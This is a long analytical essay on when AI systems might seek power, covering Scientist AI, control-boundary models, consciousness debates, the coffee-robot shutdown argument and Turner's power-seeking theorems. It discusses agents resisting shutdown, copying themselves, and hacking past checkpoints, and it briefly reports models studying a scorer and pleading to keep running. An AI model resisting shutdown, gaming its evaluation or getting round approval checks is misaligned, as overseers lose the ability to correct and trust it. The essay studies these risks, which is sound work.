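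Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took the idea of removing goals further in 2025 with a design called Scientist AI. One part would build theories that might explain the available data and estimate each theory's probability. Another part would use the theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. The system would be designed to understand the world, and it would not choose answers for the effect they might have. Researchers could use it to speed up science. They could also have it estimate the chance that a less trustworthy AI agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

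Like the text generator that only writes plans, Scientist AI would not fully meet Carlsmith's conditions. It would have the skill and much of the knowledge, but it would not use them to pursue a goal.

Even a perfectly honest question-answerer could become an agent if users add a goal, tools and a loop, just as a text generator can. For example, a short program could repeatedly query it for the command most likely to open a particular server, and try each one. Together, the program and the question-answerer would be a hacking agent, even though every answer is an accurate prediction.

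The wording of the question can also reintroduce instrumental convergence. If the program queries the question-answerer for the action most likely to get a file within a month, an accurate answer might be that the program should first copy itself to other machines, in case someone switches off the original. The question-answerer can give this answer without wanting the program to survive, because survival makes getting the file more likely. A guard could refuse such questions or block the resulting actions, but safety would then depend on the guard and on every user keeping it in place.

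Developers also have strong commercial reasons to add the loop, since many customers want a finished job and would find it slow to approve every step. Gwern (2016) raised this worry before the current systems existed, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" in the title is best read as a metaphor for the pressure to turn tools into agents.

Harmless parts of Drexler's collection of services may also form a planner when someone connects them. For example, a scheduling service might have to keep a project supplied with computing power, while a purchasing service buys more whenever the scheduler forecasts a shortage. If the staff try to close the project by taking away its computers, the scheduler will forecast a shortage and the purchasing service will replace the computers. Together the services would resist shutdown, even though neither has a concept of shutdown. This resistance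 would be easy to overcome because it is so crude, but a collection that could plan well, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive, would be more worrying.

None of this refutes the claim that an AI needs agency to seek power. A system that doesn't select actions for their results isn't seeking anything. People who accept this claim would build question-answering systems and bounded services with any level of skill, but would restrict open-ended goals, long-running loops and unsupervised tool use. Because users can easily add agency to a finished model, those restrictions have to cover them as well as laboratories.

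### When people supply the planning

A person with goals can also use a machine that has none. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, starts from Wei Dai's idea of a system that produces the most convincing arguments for any given conclusion and audience. The user could do all the planning, and the tool might be poor at everything except persuasion. Kokotajlo asks in his subtitle whether this could bring about an "AI takeover without AGI or agency".

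His forecast was much milder than the subtitle. He labelled the essay speculation and expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, along with defences against them. He thought people would become somewhat worse at working out together what is true, but that AI was unlikely to drive the world insane.

He later wrote that the "without AGI or agency" label had been a mistake, though he still thought some cases without an AI agent could count as an AI takeover. In his example, people program a persuasion tool, as a joke, to make its audience want as many paperclips as possible. They try it on themselves, it works, and they keep using it so that their enthusiasm won't fade. They then set out to conquer everyone else. Humans do all the planning, but they are pursuing an inhuman goal that the tool gave them. He called the example super unrealistic and thought it much more plausible that people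 would use such tools to strengthen their commitment to an ideology they already held.

The example also assumes that a tool could make people want almost anything. Persuasion may work much better for ideas people already find attractive, and a movement devoted to paperclips would have to compete with religions, nations and political parties that use the same tools. In that case, the likelier result is a more fanatical version of familiar conflicts, which could be terrible but would still be fought over recognisably human goals.

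Hacking is a simpler case because the tool doesn't have to change anyone's goals. A state intelligence agency could choose the targets, decide when to strike and when to hide, and use a superhuman hacking program to carry out each step. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning the operation. With a far more capable tool, the agency and its software could together satisfy all of Carlsmith's conditions, even if the software alone satisfied only one. This requires only skill from the AI, so it could become possible before anyone builds a machine that plans well.

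Obedience makes an expert AI more dangerous when its user means harm. Keep the Future Human gives the example of someone who wants a chemical weapon. Today that person has to find chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. An expert, obedient AI would remove much of that difficulty. Research that made AI do exactly what its user wanted would not help here and might make things worse.

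Human direction does impose limits, though. One person can supervise only so many operations at a time, and a group has to communicate, move money and recruit, all of which can leave traces for investigators. An autonomous system might avoid some of these limits, especially if it could run many copies of itself. Another fair objection is that the misuse of powerful technology is an old problem, and that AI's ability to serve as a weapon is weak evidence about whether it would ever act against the people in charge of it.

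When an agency seeks power and a program is one of its means, this is usually not power-seeking by an AI in the sense used here. The same is true when an ideology spreads with the help of persuasion tools. Even in the paperclip story, the tool has no aim. The consequences for everyone else might be just as bad, but the cause and the remedy are different.

Whether the operator or the program is seeking power depends on how much the operator delegates. An operator who chooses every target is the one seeking power. But if the operator asks for "as much access as possible" and leaves for a month, the program has to decide what to take and how to keep it, possibly in ways that neither the operator nor the designers intended. A useful test is whether the effort would continue, and adapt to new obstacles, after the operator stopped directing it.

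The natural policy is to control who can use dangerous AI tools. Keep the Future Human recommends strong restrictions on releasing the most powerful models for anyone to modify, because users can probably remove the safeguards. It also suggests countering mass persuasion with laws against AI systems that impersonate people and with ways to trace where content came from. A ban on general or autonomous AI would not be enough, because a system might be dangerous without being either.

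### Access and control

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished an AI system's capability from its power, which they defined as its ability to change its environment. A mediocre system in charge of a power grid has more power than a brilliant one that can't reach anything important. They therefore wanted more effort put into stopping capability from turning into power, for example by giving each system only the access its job requires.

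Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) turns a similar idea into a model that separates intelligence, knowledge and control. Intelligence is skill at choosing hypotheses that will pass a test, measured within one field and against other systems with the same information and computing budget. Knowledge is the relevant information a system can reach without doing experiments or expanding its permissions. Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its present tools, permissions and physical access.

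He gives each a score from 0 to 1 and represents the system's impact on the world as

IKC + KC + C

IKC stands for discoveries that require intelligence, knowledge and control, KC for following known procedures, and C for the effect of control alone. A system with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control score of 0.1 gets 0.3, while one with full control but only 0.1 each for intelligence and knowledge gets 1.11.

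Luuk supports this with examples from history. Archimedes was as brilliant as later scientists but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the knowledge that Einstein inherited. Leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they inherited an autocratic state. These examples make the formula plausible, but they do not establish the relative weights of its terms. Control is a factor in every term, so the whole expression equals C × (1 + K + IK). Perfect intelligence and knowledge can therefore at most triple the effect of control alone, which means the importance of control is largely built into the formula. Luuk himself calls the sum an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

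Hacking also complicates the separation. Getting better at most skills doesn't bring new permissions, so a program that writes better poetry still can't open a bank's database. But a hacking program's skill consists largely of getting permissions that nobody gave it, which Luuk classifies as an increase in control. His distinction is still useful because it shows where the program has to succeed, but C can't be treated as a fixed limit set by the program's owners.

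#### The six conditions

Luuk uses these distinctions to analyse a fast catastrophe, in which each step takes between minutes and a couple of weeks. He breaks it into six conditions. The table adds an assessment of how greater hacking skill would affect each one.

| Condition | What has to happen | Would more hacking skill make it faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Someone creates a system that is superintelligent for the setting | It could satisfy this condition, since intelligence here is relative to a field |
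| Starting knowledge | The system already knows enough to proceed, or else has to learn more | No: this depends on its training and on what it can read at the start |
| New knowledge | If it has to learn more, it does so quickly | Yes for software, where tests are fast; much less for physical experiments |
| Control | It quickly turns its knowledge into enough control for a catastrophe | Yes if only software is in the way; much less if independent people must approve |
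| Competence | Knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe | No: Luuk assumes this follows at once |
| Use | Someone or something quickly uses that ability to cause one | No: skill does not provide a motive |

A system that knows enough at the start can skip the learning step. Together the conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary for every kind, because one could also happen slowly or by accident. The formula's other two routes, following known procedures and having control, don't have to begin with superintelligence.

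Skill helps most when everything the system needs is in software. An AI hacking into computers could test an attack, see it fail and try another within seconds. If it had to invent a new material or pathogen, it would have to wait for real experiments, and greater intelligence would save time mostly by helping it avoid bad ones. The last condition is motive, but Luuk does not estimate how likely an AI is to seek power, because he assumes that misuse happens quickly and asks what would follow.

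#### What the simulation adds

He tested the reasoning with a computer simulation in which an agent works through a pool of hypotheses, many of them useless. Each test takes time, and each success can make further hypotheses available. At every step the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the pool is useful, its chance of picking a useful hypothesis is

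β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk calls an agent with β = 0.9 superintelligent and one with β = 0.1 regular. If half the hypotheses in the pool are useful, the agents' chances of picking a useful one are 95% and 55%, so superintelligence makes the search about 1.7 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches but can't exceed a factor of nine, the ratio between the two values of β.

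Some versions of the simulation include ten checkpoints where the agent has to wait for authorisation. The table gives the average time each agent took, over 100 runs, to make all the progress available to it, in the simulation's own units.

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no checkpoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with checkpoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
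| Physical, no checkpoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with checkpoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

A physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, which explains most of the difference between the two settings. The superintelligent agent has almost the same relative advantage in both, but it still has to wait for physical tests to finish.

Luuk concludes that checkpoints place a disproportionate burden on superintelligent agents, which is true in relative terms. In the digital setting, checkpoints make the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. But they add more time for the regular agent (about 56 units) than for the superintelligent agent (about 41), and the superintelligent agent still finishes first by a wide margin.

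The simulation is even less informative about hackers, because its agents can't forge an authorisation or find a way around a checkpoint. Anyone relying on checkpoints would mainly want to know whether a real hacker could do so. The simulation also represents intelligence with a single number, so it can't compare a brilliant specialist with a generalist. Luuk says it illustrates the consequences of his assumptions and is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

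He recognises that purely digital settings are the weak point, because a program that can transfer money or reconfigure a company's cloud computers at machine speed may finish before anyone responds. He therefore wants important actions to require something outside the software, such as a physical key or approval from several people. He would also divide authority so that fooling one employee isn't enough, keep critical knowledge in separate places, and by default have AI systems only give advice.

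His critics might reply that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw and that a superintelligent hacker would find it. Luuk accepts that controls would then be futile and that the only remaining protection would be alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. But he denies that superintelligence guarantees success. The hacker has to find the flaw, get what it needs to exploit it and act before anyone responds, and how hard that is depends on the system. This seems right, though defenders would still have a lot to do.

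He is less convincing when he plays down the value of limiting intelligence. In his own simulation, replacing the superintelligent agent with the regular one slows digital progress more than adding checkpoints does. He answers that if AI improves very fast, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and that if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge will also have time to work. Neither point shows that a developer should build the more intelligent system in the first place. He also argues that limiting intelligence would make AI less useful and leave the other routes to harm open, which are better reasons not to rely on that limit alone.

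### A superhuman hacker that is poor at everything else

Suppose a company builds a program that finds and exploits software flaws better than any human team. The program can't run a business, win an argument or do chemistry, and it learns other subjects slowly. The four views lead to different predictions about it.

| What matters most | Prediction | Change that would raise the danger most | Recommendation |
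|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Serious harm is possible, but lasting control over people is unlikely | Making it good at many other tasks | Allow it, with audits and a strong safety case |
| Agency | It won't seek power as a question-answerer, but might as an agent | Giving it an open-ended goal, tools and a loop | Keep it as an adviser |
| The people who direct it | It is dangerous as soon as a hostile group can use it, even without goals | Releasing it to anyone who wants it | Restrict access and watch for misuse |
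| Access and control | It can do little while isolated, but a lot where software is the only barrier | Connecting it to systems that need no independent approval | Isolate it and require outside approval for important actions |

On all four views, the program would be dangerous if a criminal gang gave it an open-ended goal and an internet connection. The views differ more when the operator is honest, such as a security company that lets the program work unsupervised for a month to find as many flaws as it can in a client's network. On the agency view, the program might take extra computers or hide from administrators to find more flaws. On Aguirre's account, this could happen, but the program's narrowness would limit how far it gets. If the main danger is the people who direct the program, an honest company should have little trouble. On Luuk's view, the outcome depends mostly on what the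 program can reach from the client's network and whether anyone else has to approve its actions.

The program's skill could make its narrowness and limited access weaker protections than they first appear. It might steal passwords that give it more control, or break into an account on a general-purpose model and use that model for tasks the program does badly. It would still need a motive, though, and enough awareness to see that more access would help.

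## Consciousness and human-like desires

Being conscious and seeking power are separate things. A machine with no experiences might still pursue control because of how people trained it, while a cow is very probably conscious but has no desire to rule. Many people nevertheless assume that an AI's motive for seeking power would have to resemble a human one, so the machine would first have to become conscious or start to crave control.

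### Intelligence and consciousness as separate axes

VanRullen thinks people expect conscious AI to be dangerous because they confuse consciousness with intelligence. More intelligent animals seem to have richer inner lives, so people naturally expect the same of more intelligent computers. He treats intelligence and consciousness as separate properties and argues that, as a first approximation, the risk to humanity's existence rises with a system's intelligence but doesn't depend on whether it is conscious.

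The word "awareness" encourages people to confuse a model's knowledge about itself with consciousness. Grey and Segerie describe a test of situational awareness in which researchers tell a model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. A model that answers in German has correctly used a fact about itself, whether or not it has experiences. The strategic awareness in Carlsmith's argument doesn't require experiences either.

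VanRullen asks what would happen if someone could make an existing AI conscious without changing its abilities. He answers that it would be about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse, or perhaps a parrot if it were a language model. It is hard to see how such a machine would threaten humanity. The comparison understates the abilities of late 2026 language models, and he admits that his animal scale is deceptive, but the argument works for any weak system. It is less convincing for strong systems, because adding consciousness to an AI with superhuman hacking skills would be less obviously safe.

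VanRullen quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that also applies to strong systems. In it, you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race, then learn that running it will also create a conscious mind. Russell says the second discovery shouldn't change your prediction at all.

He is right, but only because he takes the program's behaviour as given. A complete analysis already includes any effect that consciousness has on what the machine does. Nobody can analyse a large language model that thoroughly, so consciousness could still help shape how a real system behaves.

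VanRullen describes two ways consciousness might affect the risk from AI. First, it could make AI safer. Empathy seems to require having feelings, so a conscious machine might be more reluctant to hurt people. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano goes further and calls computers without empathy sociopaths. VanRullen is more cautious, noting that empathy with humans might also require a humanlike body or an ability to model other minds, and that humans built nuclear weapons despite being conscious.

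The other possibility is that some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or forming new concepts, depend on consciousness. If so, making today's models bigger would eventually stop working, and companies racing towards superintelligence would end up building conscious machines, perhaps without meaning to. The most dangerous systems would all be conscious, but the danger would still come from their abilities.

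The axes might also be connected through desire. The Nautilus article *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea* suggests that consciousness may be rooted in living things' drive to stay alive. If so, a conscious machine might have a survival drive, because that drive would be part of what made it conscious. On this view, however, conscious AI is a remote prospect, and an unconscious machine could still have other reasons to stay switched on.

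VanRullen argues convincingly that an AI doesn't need consciousness to be dangerous, but he doesn't show that it needs general intelligence. Both thought experiments work just as well if the first axis measures skill at hacking, so neither supports his placing the threshold above AGI.

### What machines and people believe about consciousness

A machine's belief about whether it is conscious might affect its behaviour even if consciousness itself doesn't. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) proposes designing AI with as few features as possible that theories of consciousness could apply to. His template is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with a stored output. It has almost no inner workings that a theory could identify as the basis of experience. He suggests moving real systems closer to this, for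 example by training a shallower network to reproduce a deep one's answers.

An AI that knew engineers had built it this way could have a justified belief that it was not conscious. Hoel argues that it would then have no self-centred moral reason to resist being shut down or changed, because neither would harm anyone who mattered for their own sake. It also could not justify seeking power by appealing to its own welfare. He also worries that an AI that believes it is conscious and adopts a moral theory such as utilitarianism might conclude that its welfare, or that of AI systems in general, outweighs humanity's.

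Hoel's argument depends on whether an AI believes it is conscious, not on whether it is. He thinks current AI may already be unconscious, but says people get none of the benefits without proof. He also considers the possibility that a system designed to be unconscious is conscious anyway. The AI would then wrongly believe, as its makers do, that it is unconscious, and by his reasoning it should accept shutdown as readily as a machine that really had no experiences. An unconscious machine that believed it was conscious would have self-centred reasons to resist shutdown.

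Hoel concedes that an unconscious AI could still resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, such as the greater good. It might deceive people or improve itself faster than they could make it safe, and people could use it to do harm. Simply training a model to deny that it is conscious might make it more deceptive, so he wants its belief that it is not conscious to be justified. He also accepts that his designs may need more computing power and only weak versions may be practical for the most advanced models.

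Another problem is that most arguments about power-seeking don't depend on self-interest. Bostrom's sand-counting machine has a reason to stay on because it hasn't finished counting, and learning that it wasn't conscious wouldn't change that. Hoel's argument applies only to an AI that already cares about which beings matter morally and acts on the answer. Some language models may be like that, so the proposal could remove one source of risk, but it would do little to restrain a planner that cared only about its task.

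In *Illusions of AI consciousness* (*Science*, 2025), Yoshua Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino warn that people who see AI systems as conscious may want to give them rights or a goal of self-preservation. A sufficiently intelligent system with that goal might try to control people or get rid of them to avoid being turned off. A legal right to survive could also prevent governments from shutting down a dangerous class of systems. They compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is difficult even though nobody thinks bombs have rights. They recommend building AI that looks and works more like a tool.

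Freedom from shutdown is a form of power, so an AI system granted a right to it would gain power without seeking it. The people granting the right could be wrong about whether the system was conscious. Landymore, in *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, reports that Bengio has since argued against AI rights on the grounds that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments.

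*On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a commentary, agrees about building tools but points out that apparent consciousness is only one of many possible causes of dangerous self-preservation. It adds that refusing a misaligned system such a right might make it less willing to cooperate, and could seriously wrong it if it was conscious. VanRullen similarly imagines an otherwise harmless AI that attacks humanity because people have mistreated it. Hoel has the opposite worry, that treating AI well in case it is conscious would give it more to lose from shutdown and encourage it to demand further concessions. These are mostly guesses about how future systems would respond to their treatment, with little evidence to choose between them.

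### The drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Much of human motivation came from natural selection, a competitive process that rewarded beating rivals and collecting resources. Pinker sees no reason to expect the same goals in a machine that engineers designed.

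The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, made the same case in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Orangutans are highly intelligent, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Among humans, the people who pursue power are rarely the most intelligent. AI never had to evolve, so Zador and LeCun conclude that it has no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give it.

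Their premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to argue for worrying about AI. Both sides accept that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but they disagree about whether a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to seek power.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an online argument in which Russell described to LeCun a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance of being switched off is q. The robot's expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better for any q above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a fear of death.

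The robot's world contains little more than coffee, a person and two switches, so the robot doesn't need general intelligence to have a reason to disable the person, either. But it must be able to take the person and the switches into account.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they fight back. LeCun added that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. Both objections fit into the same calculation. If r is the chance that pressing the button backfires and the robot gets no coffee, and d is a penalty for harming someone, the robot presses only if

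q > r + d

If the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to protect the person. Russell was right about the robot he described, but a small change makes it safe, as his critics argued.

The harder problem is making the penalty cover every harmful action. A robot that loses points only for hurting people could still lock them out of the kitchen. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off-switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that he wanted to avoid that too. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many such exceptions to list.

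Other goals can also outweigh a reason to avoid shutdown, much as scruples can restrain the employee in Carlsmith's example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. A robot that wants both to fetch coffee and to obey its owner can have a reason to avoid shutdown and a reason to accept it. The argument from instrumental convergence needs further assumptions to show that the reason to avoid shutdown would outweigh the other. Theorems about how often randomly chosen goals favour staying on address part of this problem.

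LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones. He pointed to orangutans, which could presumably benefit from power but don't try to dominate one another. The example shows that intelligent beings need not be domineering, but it is weaker evidence about machines with other goals. An animal that feeds alone may have little to gain from controlling others, while a company's AI agent might gain a lot from extra computers.

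### Can designers choose the goals?

LeCun compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to build. Pinker similarly thinks disaster stories require people who are clever enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

Russell answered that companies already build powerful systems with the wrong goals. Facebook, for example, had once chosen what to show people by maximising clicks, and later stopped. LeCun thought this proved his point, because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it. He argued that designers should make goals easy to change, and he expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can edit their goals directly. Russell replied that Facebook was lucky it could reset the system. Correction works if people notice a fault in time and the system doesn't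 resist, but a planner with a bad goal may have a reason to resist.

LeCun also suggested stopping a rogue superintelligence with a machine built solely to defeat it, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". If that were true, narrow AI would look more dangerous, since a specialist that could defeat a superintelligence might also defeat human defenders. Summing up the debate, Bengio took Russell to be worried that such machines would be armed and could themselves have the wrong goals.

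LeCun also said in 2019 that a coffee robot has no reason to avoid shutdown once it has delivered the coffee, which remains a good argument for giving AI short, bounded tasks. His claim that essentially no AI system was autonomous was fair then, but it doesn't describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

It has also become harder to argue that engineers can edit a machine's goals directly, because a language model has no line of code that specifies its goals. Its developers choose the training text and which answers to reward, but they can't be sure what tendencies will result. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a personal blog, quotes a proposal for what LeCun calls "objective-driven" AI, systems whose structure would force them to pursue only the goals people give them and to respect guardrails. People could then set goals more directly, but they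 would still have to specify the right ones.

Machines could also evolve in future. Grey and Segerie point out that if AI systems could copy themselves across the internet and adapt, the copies best at avoiding detection and paying for their own computers would spread. Selection could then favour self-preservation even if nobody intended it. This wouldn't require consciousness or general intelligence, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without either.

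*Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, from Human Progress, replies that AI development is more like domestication, because developers, customers and regulators decide which models survive and mostly favour friendly ones. In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry defends a similar view against biologists and AI researchers who have warned about "evolvable AI". The domestication argument is convincing while people control which systems get copied, but it gives little reassurance about a system that has escaped and can copy itself.

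### Motives learned from human writing

A language model may acquire evolved motives without evolving, including the survival instinct that Zador and LeCun thought AI would lack. It learns by predicting text, most of it written by humans, who write a great deal about fearing death, losing jobs and resenting those in charge. A model that becomes good at continuing such text may also become good at behaving like the people in it.

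An AI could seek power without any inner experience. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* describes dozens of ChatGPT users who contacted its author in early 2025 because the chatbot was claiming to wake up and have inner experiences. Such claims are weak evidence of consciousness, because chatbots are trained on human writing, which includes many descriptions of people's inner lives. But a model that copies those descriptions might also copy how people protect themselves. For example, an AI trained on many stories about mistreated servants might rebel like one without feeling mistreated.

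*Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that self-preservation in current models is most likely a pattern inherited from human writing. It also says that today's models are not AGI and don't work out instrumental goals from final goals by themselves. The claim about instrumental goals is too strong, because the Hugging Face agents' attempt to study the scorer looks like a step towards doing well on their test. A model can work out an instrumental goal in one case and imitate people in another.

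*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows how training text can teach a model to argue for its own survival. The researchers trained models on single replies that objected to shutdown or replacement because of what would be lost, such as working relationships and unfinished work. They then tested the models in 36 scenarios of up to eight turns each and had a judge score each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation that scored 8 contained a clear plea to keep running, but no refusal or deception.

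This experiment also shows why a model's explanations can't establish where its motives come from. "I still have work to finish" sounds like instrumental reasoning, but the training replies included that argument, so a model could repeat it without having any plan that depended on finishing the work.

If these motives come mainly from imitation, breadth matters because broader training data gives a system more human behavior to copy. A program trained only on Go positions has no human stories to imitate, while a language model has a vast number, even if it is bad at planning. Broad training could therefore give a system a reason to resist shutdown before it is skilled enough to succeed. A specialist hacking system trained only on code would probably acquire fewer human motives, though programmers' comments and messages might contain some.

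### How to distinguish imitation from instrumental reasoning

The two explanations lead to different predictions about when a model will resist. The table is based on the assumption that the reasoning model cares only about completing its task.

| Situation | If the model imitates people | If it reasons from its task |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | It may still object | It has no reason to object |
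| A better system will take over the same task | It may plead to keep its place | It should accept, and might even help |
| The notice is a dull technical message with nothing about death or replacement | It should resist less | It should resist as much, if it understands the effect |
| Developers retrain it on stories of machines that accept shutdown, leaving its task and planning ability unchanged | It should resist less | It should still resist when shutdown would prevent success |
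| Success depends on an unfamiliar resource that people rarely write about | It is unlikely to try to obtain it | It should try to obtain it if it sees the benefit |

The case of the better successor is especially useful because a system whose only goal is to get a job done has no reason to prefer doing it itself, while people often want to do the job themselves. Researchers would have to make sure that the successor had the same goal, since such a system could reasonably resist a replacement that would abandon the task.

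*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for self-preservation in logically inconsistent decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing old software with something better, except when the model itself is the old software. This inconsistency would be good evidence that the model is biased towards itself. If the replacement would do the same job better, it would also be evidence that the model was not reasoning only from its task.

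Differences between models are harder to interpret. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that resistance in shutdown tests varied between companies' models, and concludes that training choices matter more than anything inherent in language models. That seems plausible, but training could strengthen either imitation or a determination to finish tasks. A model with no motive to survive might also resist because its instructions conflict. If someone tells it both to complete a job and to allow shutdown, it may follow the wrong instruction.

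The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. *Existential Indifference* argues that if self-preservation is a learned pattern, developers can train it away with different examples. It also proposes preventing a system from considering its own existence when it plans. That might stop the system from protecting itself, but it could still have reasons to take money or computers for its task.

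The two sources can also combine. A model that imitates people may learn to imitate their planning, since many characters in human writing lie, steal and hide to get what they want. The model could pick up a motive from a story and then plan how to act on it in a computer network that no story describes.

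## Mathematical results on when agents seek power

Russell and LeCun's argument about the coffee robot depended on the details of one robot's goal. Several researchers have tried to prove what holds for most of the goals a robot could have. Their theorems are the most exact versions of instrumental convergence so far, and because a proof has to state its assumptions, we can check whether general intelligence is one of them.

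### Counting goals

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent acting over time. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, and a rule giving the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. In a board game, for example, each position is a state and each legal move is an action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience. A reward t steps from now counts for γ^t times its full value. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

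In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined whether expecting AI to seek power was just anthropomorphism, as Pinker, Zador and LeCun suspected. They asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions in a fixed environment.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To find the power of a state, they work out how well an optimal agent could do from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

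Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best total reward available from state s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to an "off" state, where the robot stays for good. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can enter any one and stay there. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. From "off" the robot can get only one reward, which averages 1/2, so the power of that state is 1/2. From the corridor it can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three random numbers averages 3/4.

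A very patient robot gives little weight to the moment it spends in the corridor, so it compares the four places where it could end up. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for three quarters of goals and switching off is best for the rest.

The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform. Any four different reward values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest value in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues' general proof uses the same symmetry. Whenever a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for a room produces a goal that makes staying on the best choice. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean a majority of such rearrangements.

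The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown always depends on the environment. With n rooms, it is n/(n + 1), so a thousand rooms would bring it to 99.9%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) overstates the theorem by taking it to mean that goals which don't favour avoiding shutdown have a probability smaller than any positive number. At the fork, their probability is one quarter.

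### What counts as intelligent in the proof

Turner and colleagues treat an optimal policy as a reasonable formal version of a "highly intelligent" agent. Unlike in Legg and Hutter's measure, breadth doesn't count under this definition, because a policy only has to be optimal in one environment. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly would qualify even if it could do nothing else.

The theorem therefore assumes competence, but not breadth, in an environment where some actions keep more options open than others. Whether the result is worrying depends on what those options are. In Pac-Man, for example, a dead player can't reach any other state, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, which is no cause for concern.

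An agent whose model contains only a Go board, as AlphaGo's did, never faces a choice about being shut off, because no move leads to an "off" state. The theorem still applies to the game to some extent, since resigning on the first move would be a mistake under most ways of valuing final positions.

Foresight matters as well. If γ is 0, the robot at the fork cares only about the next state, so it compares the reward for "off" with the reward for the corridor. These are equally likely to be higher, and the preference for staying on disappears. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour staying on is

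1/2 + γ/4

which rises from 50% for a robot with no patience to 75% for one with unlimited patience. A robot that cares about the future but can plan only one step ahead is no better off than the impatient one. It doesn't know that the corridor leads anywhere.

Dangerous power-seeking could still require broad abilities in practice, because a real company is far more complicated than a simple diagram of branching choices. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and they acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal.

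### Imperfect agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, because real systems are never perfect. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as its reward function, can change which outcome it brings about. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged into n settings that don't, with no overlap between the resulting groups, then at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it.

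"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" gives the example of a Pac-Man game with three possible endings: a ghost, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and the ghost is worth most in two of them. A Pac-Man that picks the ending worth most therefore survives in the other four. A Pac-Man that walks into the ghost whatever the rewards are isn't retargetable, so the paper's theorem doesn't apply to it.

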